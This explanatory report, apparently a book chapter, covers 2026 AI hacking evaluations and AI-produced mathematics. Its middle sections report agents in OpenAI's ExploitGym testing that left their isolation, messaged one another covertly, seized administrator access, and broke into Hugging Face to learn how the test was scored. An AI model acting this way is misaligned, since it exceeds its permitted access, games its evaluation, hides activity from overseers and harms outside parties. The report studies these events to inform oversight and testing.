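| Model | Complete attacks, "The Last Ones" | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks, "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 | none |
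| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | not found | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not found | none reported |

The rise from three to six could be luck, since two equally good versions would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The three successes on "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, are better evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger. A test result therefore describes only the version tested, and a developer can have a better version under the same name a few weeks later.

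The institute also tracks a time horizon for hacking, which it calculates much as METR does. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, put the doubling time at roughly eight months. The length of the tasks that models completed half the time had grown from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the horizon at 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

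It is not clear by how much, because this test had also reached its limit. The longest task takes a person 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, although the institute allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the limit on its ranges. Without that cap, models succeed too often for the institute to calculate a horizon. The institute keeps the cap so that it can compare new models with old ones, and acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do. The latest models' horizons are therefore a lower bound on their ability, at least on tasks of this kind. Experts had timed only a little over a third of the tasks, and the other lengths are estimates.

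### What became of the sceptics' arguments

Most people could not test Mythos Preview, so they had to argue from what Anthropic and the institute had published. The journalist Tom Quinn thought it was unclear whether the model was the fundamental threat Anthropic described, because the institute could not tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, criticised "fear-based marketing" around restricted releases, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance*. His complaint has some merit, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to sell also advertises how good it is, though Altman was selling a competing product.

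The test of GPT-5.5 weakened the suspicion that Anthropic had exaggerated the ability itself. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute found the two models to be at a similar level and saw hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. As Anthropic had predicted, Mythos Preview was not unique for long, so defenders had only a short head start before another frontier model reached a similar level.

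Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, about 200 each, and that Anthropic was admitting about 150 more organisations. The count comes from Anthropic and its partners, and without a comparison with older tools, we can't tell how many of the flaws those tools would have found. But the partners were searching their own code and could check whether a flaw was real. If even a modest share of the flaws were new, the model had practical value beyond publicity.

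None of this answered Quinn's objection, because finding flaws in one's own code is different from getting past somebody else's defences. In July, OpenAI's models provided the first strong evidence on whether AI could do the latter.

### The breach at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym. This set of tasks measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online, and then attacked Hugging Face in search of material related to the test.

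The table follows OpenAI's technical report on the incident and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training get online without permission | Around this time, one team at OpenAI sees some of this and some of the agents' messages |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity in an ExploitGym run | On-call staff at OpenAI, who advise that the run need not stop |
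| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI's incident responders |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | OpenAI |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects an AI attacker but cannot identify the model |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach | The public, without the source |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data | Neither company has made the connection |
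| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI reveals more activity by agents | OpenAI, which sees no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |

Hugging Face realised that an AI system was attacking it before OpenAI knew about the attack. A language model that sorts Hugging Face's security alerts had helped to flag the intrusion. To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face had AI agents go through more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried frontier models from commercial providers, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers instead.

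But Hugging Face could not tell from the evidence in its own systems who was responsible. It did not know whether the attacker had used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described an unnamed attacker on 20 July. That day OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had come across the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

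OpenAI's staff first saw parts of the problem around 26 May, about 55 days before it was identified on 20 July. By 27 June, responders had linked the unusual activity to an ExploitGym run and to the agents' improvised message board. Yet according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July incident were unaware of the board and of what it meant that agents were communicating. In June the agents had exploited a previously unknown flaw to get administrator access, which demonstrated the ability that the test was meant to measure. Staff treated this as an infrastructure fault, repaired the service and resumed testing. Its significance is easier to see in hindsight, since on-call staff deal with many alerts that come to nothing.

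The breach also answers part of Quinn's objection, though for different models. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The company's security staff detected the attack within days. The agents had advantages that a single model on a test range lacks, including login credentials that users had accidentally left exposed on the internet. So the breach shows that AI agents can get into a defended company, but not that they can do so unnoticed or that one agent could have done it alone.

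### Six days of outside investigation

For the first weeks, outsiders depended on what the two companies chose to release. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that its models were trying to get the test's solutions from Hugging Face's database. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were pressing OpenAI for details, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions because the investigation was still under way. It also reported that by 29 July Hugging Face had published a 23-page report and OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its first announcement.

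That day three investigators arrived at OpenAI, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. They originally had two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. That is at most 18 person-days, about a twelfth of the time METR's researchers later spent at Anthropic on one report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August, presents their findings.

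OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages to their senders and concluded that their records covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

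Wijk and colleagues also disagreed with OpenAI's first explanation of the motive. They found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Many already had the right answers, but had inferred from a published paper that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, so the attack gained the agents nothing. OpenAI's August report gives a similar account.

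According to the investigators, agents on the board did things they could not have done alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. METR's tasks and the institute's ranges score separate attempts, so if hundreds of agents working together can do more than the best single agent, these tests underestimate what somebody with a large budget could do.

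However, the investigators could not read most of the evidence themselves. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. Even if each record had only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 65,000 hours, or about 34 working years, to read them all. The investigators instead used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to read the records. This took roughly $400,000 of free computing credit, and OpenAI raised its limit on their requests tenfold over the three visits.

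The AI analysts made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators took some time to notice. The investigators also worried that the analysts had made the agents look better coordinated or less deceptive than they were. They found no instance of GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but could not rule it out. The counts of agents deserve more trust than the descriptions of what the agents were doing, because the counts are easier to check.

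More access improved the findings. On the first two visits, the team had only about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI provided nearly 1,200, selected by searching for use of the message board. Until then, the investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often in the messages, meant a stage in a joint project. It was the name of an agent, usually one that had assigned work to many of the others. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, the published report might have included this mistake.

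The investigators could not run the main research model, which OpenAI had also blocked its own researchers from using. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well the safeguards had worked, and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including the causes, could take weeks or months. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, though the investigators wrote that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. They took no payment, but they admitted that some of their decisions in drafting the report were affected by not wanting to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in.

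California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, during the investigation, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical, the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. It classed Astra as Critical 25 days later, on 1 September. A hacking test can produce a convincing demonstration in days, whereas a biology trial with novices takes most of a year. So when OpenAI and Anthropic each acted on a "cannot rule out" verdict in biology in 2025, they had no quick way to settle it.

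OpenAI also had evidence from another internal model in Astra's family. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, describes a separate test on 19 July in which agents running on that model found material left behind by the earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to the internal service. This was a reason to suspect that Astra would be a capable hacker. It does not show what Astra would have done, because the two models' later training differed, as OpenAI stresses.

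Outsiders had very little chance to check this evidence. METR's agreement did not cover the attack on OpenAI's systems, so readers depend on OpenAI's account. CrowdStrike, a security company assisting OpenAI's lawyers, helped validate that account.

Testing Astra was also difficult. An evaluator would need a version with the safeguards off, which only OpenAI can supply, and a test hard enough to separate Astra from earlier models. The two ranges that the UK institute described in the spring were not hard enough, because the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had already completed both. Even a perfect score would have shown only that Astra was at least roughly as good as that checkpoint.

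Altman's complaint about marketing now applied to his own company as well, since customers could also take a Critical rating as a sign that the model was unusually able. But the rating also brought burdens for OpenAI. It was strengthening its safeguards because of both the breach and Astra's abilities, and had accepted slower research in exchange for stricter controls after the breach. These burdens make it less likely that the rating was purely promotional, but they do not show that it was correct.

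### Why harder hacking tests are expensive

Many hacking tests can no longer distinguish between the best models. Cisco built its own test for its security models because it had no better way to measure them. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95%, companies may be training on the test.

To test whether a model can find and exploit a flaw that nobody has explained to it, an evaluator needs unpublished flaws, because the model may have read about public ones in training or may be able to look them up. Unpublished flaws are valuable to attackers, so EquiStamp would have to pay $50,000 to $100,000 for each one.

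An evaluator who buys a flaw also has to decide whether to tell the software's maker. The maker could then fix it, but the flaw would probably become public and lose much of its value as a test. Keeping it secret leaves every user of the software exposed. One frontier developer dismissed the cost and told EquiStamp's chief executive that its model could use the open internet as an "exploit finder" to discover new flaws. That would be cheaper, but it would let a model with reduced safeguards look for weaknesses in software that other people depend on, and the July breach showed that this can go badly wrong.

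Computing adds to the cost, since ten attempts by a single model at one of the institute's ranges can use a billion tokens. The institute also plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, because undefended ones will soon be too easy. Someone has to build and run those defences, and ideally time human experts against them as well.

Checking that each task can be solved also takes a lot of work. It is hard to tell in advance whether a flaw can be used, and the ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs may be impossible to exploit in the intended way. Before the breach, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. In most tests a broken task only lowers the score, but here broken tasks gave persistent agents a reason to keep looking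 for other ways to pass, some of which took them outside the test.

### Whether testing before release comes too late

The breach strongly supports the view of Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, quoted by Axios, that public release is "no longer the important barrier for harm". The research model behind most of the attack was never going to be released, so a rule requiring outside testing before release would not have covered it. A model can also be more dangerous inside the company than after release, because it may run without the safeguards that customers' versions have. The agents in this attack ran without them. Wijk and colleagues did not test those safeguards, but thought they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

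There were also signs during training. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model, it found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the systems around them, and that unauthorised messages between agents had become more common. OpenAI found these patterns after improving its monitoring software with the knowledge of what had gone wrong. An outsider watching the run might have raised the alarm in May or June, but would not have known what to look for. OpenAI's own staff saw some of the behaviour in May and did not grasp its importance.

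Hobbhahn's argument is weaker for misuse by customers. A customer who wants help with an attack usually can't use the model until it is on sale, and the safeguards against such misuse may not be finished until shortly before then. Testing the final version is still the best way to find out whether those safeguards work. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview is another reason to test late, because a result from the middle of training may understate what the finished model can do.

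Testing during training would also take much more of the evaluators' time. METR spent ten business days on Claude Opus 5.5. Examining a model that thoroughly at five points in its training would take 50 business days, and developers train many models that they never release. Continuous monitoring by software would take less of the evaluators' time, because people would look only at what it flags. OpenAI has since agreed to let METR examine one run, its largest using reinforcement learning.

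Testing earlier is also risky, because measuring a model's full hacking ability means running it with its safeguards off. Lawrence Chan told Axios that earlier testing, tighter isolation and monitoring would all help, but would not solve the basic problem of containing something far cleverer than the people who built the container. The July breach happened during a test that OpenAI ran to decide what safeguards its models needed. An outside evaluator running the same test would need isolation at least as good as a frontier developer's, and probably better, since OpenAI's failed.

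## Mathematical results, which specialists must check

A mathematical proof is either valid or invalid, and anyone can check a published one without access to the model that wrote it. Evaluators in biology and hacking, by contrast, argue about what a test score means and depend on developers for access to models. Software can now do part of the checking in mathematics, but mathematicians are still short of time because models produce proofs faster than people can read them and software can't judge whether a result is new or important.

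### FrontierMath and its funder

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems, in late 2024. An AI system had just reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, and Epoch wanted something harder. More than 70 mathematicians helped develop the test, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025). According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), experts wrote and vetted the problems, which typically take a researcher in the right field several hours, or several days for the hardest.

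*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), whose author wrote problems for the test, reports that every answer had to be one exact number of at least about 20 digits, however abstract the question. This rule made the test practical, because a computer can mark such an answer instantly and nobody can guess it. But a model may reach the right number by a shortcut or an unproved assumption, so a high score doesn't show that it can write a proof.

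The best models solved about 2% of the problems at launch. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50*, the organisers generally expected scores to stay below 5% for years. Within months, scores were between 10% and 25%. Epoch then commissioned 50 harder problems, called Tier 4, and suggested that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a fact that became widely known only after the company announced an impressive score on it. OpenAI also had access to nearly all the problems and solutions, while Epoch kept back 50 for independent tests. According to *Thinking Machines*, both organisations stressed that a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the problems. Outsiders can't verify a verbal agreement, and a company can benefit from having a test even if it never trains on it, for instance by using the scores to choose between versions of a model. Testing on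 the 50 held-back problems would expose a large unfair advantage but could easily miss a small one, because a model that could solve a quarter of such problems would usually solve anywhere from 7 to 19 of the 50.

The disputed score was OpenAI's claim in December 2024 that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. The released version solved about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The two tests used different versions of both the model and the problem set, and OpenAI may have allowed more computing time, so the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated. But for four months readers had only OpenAI's figure. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that, as of September 2025, no model had reached 25% in Epoch's own tests. GPT-5 came closest with 24.83%, and o3 was fifth.

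### Errors in the answer key

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were right. After people checked them, Epoch released a new version in June that addressed errors in 42% of problems. According to the reference wiki systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. Experts had written and vetted the test, but some of these errors remained in it for more than a year, and many were found only with the help of AI.

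Errors like these lower the maximum possible score without readers knowing. Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4. If the stored answer was wrong in all 19, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62%. Some of the errors may have left the stored answer correct, in which case the maximum was higher. Shortly before the revision, Epoch tested a Google system on 48 of the problems and it solved 23, or 48%, a record at the time (*AI co-mathematician* (2026)). Epoch's staff entered the problems and collected the answers themselves, so Google's developers never saw the problems. The system had no limit on computing, unlike most models Epoch tests, so its score isn't strictly comparable with theirs. A reader who took 48% to mean that half the test was still too hard for the system may have been badly wrong.

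The corrected tier has 43 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). That was about 14 months after Tier 4 launched.

Epoch's next test consists of unsolved problems. For each one, somebody has to write a verifier, a program that can recognise a correct answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* says that the problems and verifiers take a lot of work to produce, and that paying mathematicians is the project's main cost. OpenAI is the only organisation that has bought access to the verifiers, though this time Epoch owns the test. Epoch removed two problems in July 2026 because their verifiers might not have recognised correct solutions, and it counts a solution in its headline chart only after a mathematician has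 confirmed it (Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026)).

### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, began cataloguing them on a website. By late summer 2026 the site listed 1,217 problems, of which 652 were unsolved.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, claimed on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on another eleven. Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. When his site lists a problem as open, it means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published and Bloom had missed. Weil deleted the post. The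 literature search was still useful, because such papers are scattered and use inconsistent terms.

Bloom could correct the claim alone because he knew exactly what his own labels meant. Volunteers have since made such corrections less dependent on him. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, and others keep a public list of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. They distinguish full solutions from partial and failed ones and record whether a later search found an earlier solution in the literature.

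Genuine solutions followed in 2026. In May, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. But Bloom pointed out that many of the other problems AI solved were obscure, and that their solutions were slight variations on known techniques. The number solved is therefore a poor measure of ability unless someone who knows the field has weighted the problems.

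In a lecture that year, Tao said that companies giving such demonstrations announce their successes but not their failures, and often don't disclose the cost. He said it is unclear how much mathematicians guided the model, or how much of the solution was already in print. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) also notes that nobody had compared different models on the same problems. Its test is meant to fill most of these gaps. Bloom picked the 68 open problems he considered the most interesting and difficult, each good enough that a human who solved it could publish in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five problems of that quality.

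Each model got one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing, 72 hours of working time and no human help. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, often with bigger budgets, and it solved three more. The table covers all the attempts on those five problems that Adamczewski and Bloom report.

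| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Colouring infinite networks | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside dense networks | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Networks that avoid a given pattern | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

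A single cheap attempt did not reliably show what Astra could do, because Astra failed two times out of three on the last two problems. Spending more did not always help, since Epoch made 172 more attempts on 56 of the other problems and none succeeded. The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution.

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets such as 1, 2, 4, 8, in which every selection of numbers has a different sum. Erdős asked how small the largest number in such a set can be, and conjectured that in a set of *n* numbers it can't fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The fraction is 1/2 for powers of two, and was about 0.22 for the best construction previously known. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can get as close to zero as you like in large enough sets, though its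 proof doesn't establish how large. While trying to understand the argument, Bloom rewrote it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found this more natural. He calls his summaries of the five solutions placeholders until experts write proper papers.

Adamczewski and Bloom concluded in September that the ability was "both new and limited". *FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) records that people or models had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of those solutions came from a single release by OpenAI. The September result fairly measured five models under one budget, but it was a poor guide to what a model OpenAI was already training would do a month later.

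Mathematicians noticed in their own work that AI had improved. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution. The virologists who took SecureBio's test had said they didn't use language models at all, but the rise in mathematics suggests that a specialist community can change its habits quickly once the tools help with its actual problems.

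### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Epoch could run hundreds of attempts without hiring referees because the models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's core, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier results. Epoch also runs each submission through a second program, Comparator, which confirms that the model has proved exactly the statement Epoch supplied. This stops a model from changing the definition of a word in the problem or assuming the result as an extra axiom. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) acknowledges that Lean surely contains bugs, but Epoch expects that they will very rarely let a false proof through.

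Human refereeing is far slower than checking a proof in Lean. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests models on problems that its contributors have solved but never published, and it accepts proofs in ordinary language. In its second round, thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three people on each. Referees must repeat this work for every new system. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness on such problems "is hard to establish without expert review". Unlike Lean, referees also judge novelty, clarity and citations, and can say that a flawed proof needs only a small repair.

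Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, says that writing a proof in Lean has traditionally been "excruciatingly tedious". The disproof of the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that was not yet in Lean's library. A model can therefore find a correct proof and still fail Epoch's test. Now that models can translate proofs into Lean themselves, cost matters more than human patience.

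Somebody still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Another team ran an AI agent on 353 Erdős problems that volunteers had translated into Lean, and the agent resolved nine statements. By Adamczewski and Bloom's count, it unambiguously settled only four problems. One of the doubtful cases, problem 741, depended on the meaning of "density". The agent disproved the statement under one reading and proved it under another, and the problem is still open under a third. Lean can confirm both results but cannot establish which reading Erdős intended.

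A statement may be only a few lines long, so checking it takes much less time than checking a proof. Epoch reused statements for 50 of its 68 problems from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Epoch, whose staff are not Lean experts, said that errors might remain and sought further review. A handful of people can review the statements, whereas refereeing hundreds of long proofs would take a large share of the specialists in a field.

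### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with some tiny part of the fluid reaching infinite speed in a finite time. The question is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the institute offers $1 million for an answer.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that the answer is yes. The flow in its proof starts at rest and is driven by a smooth outside force, which is one of the versions of the problem that the Clay Institute specified. About 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates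 the computing cost at $6 million to $10 million. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

OpenAI's staff steered the work. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem and moved more agents onto Navier–Stokes after a related problem was solved. They also used software to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them to the others. The result shows what a very large team of agents can do with some human management and millions of dollars. It is weaker evidence about what one agent can do for an ordinary user.

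Mathematicians trusted the result quickly because of Lean. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the code ran as expected and that the consensus was that the proof is correct. He added that the 166-page paper "doesn't teach us much". James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields Medal winner, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. On 11 September, 25 winners of the medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a statement complaining of "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians.

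Four weeks after the announcement, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, so the mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the result. OpenAI said its models might have produced two distinct proofs. If so, no machine had checked the argument in the 166-page paper that specialists spent September trying to understand, though the Lean code still supports the claim that fluids can break down in this way.

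### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts from the same unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says it consulted an advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI had set up the group in September, after drawing complaints for announcing more than 100 solved problems without identifying them. The group asked AI companies to publish results promptly, to disclose the model, prompts and computing used, and to avoid turning breakthroughs into marketing (Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*). The group has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

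Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, reviewed the release in its first days. OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. The evaluation covered about 4,000 problems, so the model produced a publishable result on roughly 9% of them. Leech et al. contrast this with OpenAI's earlier rate of 45%, though the two rates may well come from different sets of problems. Only ten of the results come with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts.

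Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. They used as much computing on average as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. Exceptions included a result on the Riemann zeta function and a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which followed other procedures, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If the ordinary results hold up, the release shows more about the model's general ability than the Navier–Stokes result does, because many customers could afford three hours of computing. Knowing the number of attempts also answers part of Tao's complaint about unreported failures. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also wants OpenAI to name the problems that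 the model couldn't solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

About 156 of the 372 main results (42%) have a complete Lean proof. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Human readers must check the other 216 or so. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the two related ones. It also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Within four days, it had withdrawn or revised 17 of the 722 manuscripts. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in advanced mathematics. There are probably more errors, because few people can have read more than a small part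 of the release by then. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable, and some to contain errors that may be serious.

First Proof's experience gives a rough idea of how much work is left. At its ratio of 30 referees to 39 submissions, 722 manuscripts would need about 555 referees. If Lean settles the 156 results it covers, and each of the other families needs one review, about 166 referees would be enough. Machine checking would then have saved several hundred experts a lot of reading. But this assumes that the statements are right, and First Proof chose problems with short proofs. Referees also need the right speciality, and only a few people in the world may qualify for some of these problems.

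The writing makes the results harder to check. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him, Infobae reports. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, though, found that the ones he looked at were better at citing other people's work. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a senior colleague tried to read a solution to one of his favourite problems and told her that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. When Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the best-known results, its reply described the result as a serious hallucination. The reply may have been wrong, since a new proof of a famous problem looks much like the many bad ones in a model's training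 data, but it is a reason for caution about leaving the refereeing to other models.

Some people who understand the results are impressed. Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, thinks the release matters more than Navier–Stokes and marks a new era. The Association for Human Mathematics, however, called the release of more than 700 files at once a display of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the very specialised questions, and suggested that the model had posed them. OpenAI didn't answer when Scientific American asked about this. If the model did pose them, the 9% success rate is harder to interpret, because a model that picks its own problems may pick ones it can solve.

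Nearly two months later, experts still hadn't checked the Hodge proof. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary, reports that a number theorist told the Financial Times that the result had simplified his own work, but that he didn't know whether anyone yet understood the proof. The same summary says that in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had obtained with Claude, and that researchers verified it within about a week. This is weak evidence for a proof of what may be the most famous open problem in mathematics, because the report is second-hand and doesn't name the researchers.

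OpenAI has tried the opposite approach with a third Millennium problem. On 26 October it said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of particle physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. It is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides whether they believe it. This avoids another flood of unchecked claims, but it also prevents outside specialists from looking for mistakes. Publishing the proof, clearly labelled as unverified, would let far more people work on it, although some would no doubt ignore the label.

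### Who made the discovery

Lean doesn't show where an idea came from. In August 2026, before the large release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gave a new bound on how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of 1,000 or more dimensions. The proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by the mathematician Miller and a collaborator, which OpenAI's paper presented as its own. Miller told Scientific American that this "points to research misconduct". The bound may still be new and correct, but readers who didn't know the 2016 paper would have given the model too much credit for the bound, and probably only specialists in the subject knew that paper.

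The Navier–Stokes proof led to a worse dispute. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been using several AI models, including OpenAI's, to help them work on closely related problems. OpenAI says it began its own effort after hearing a rumour about them. Buckmaster suspects that the company's staff or agents knew more about his approach than they admitted. OpenAI denies that anyone accessed the pair's work, but says it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that both teams also relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Martínez-Zoroa worked it out without computers, beginning with his doctoral dissertation of 2021. OpenAI's agents completed a difficult last step in a programme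 that people had started, which is impressive but shows a narrower ability than solving the problem from scratch.

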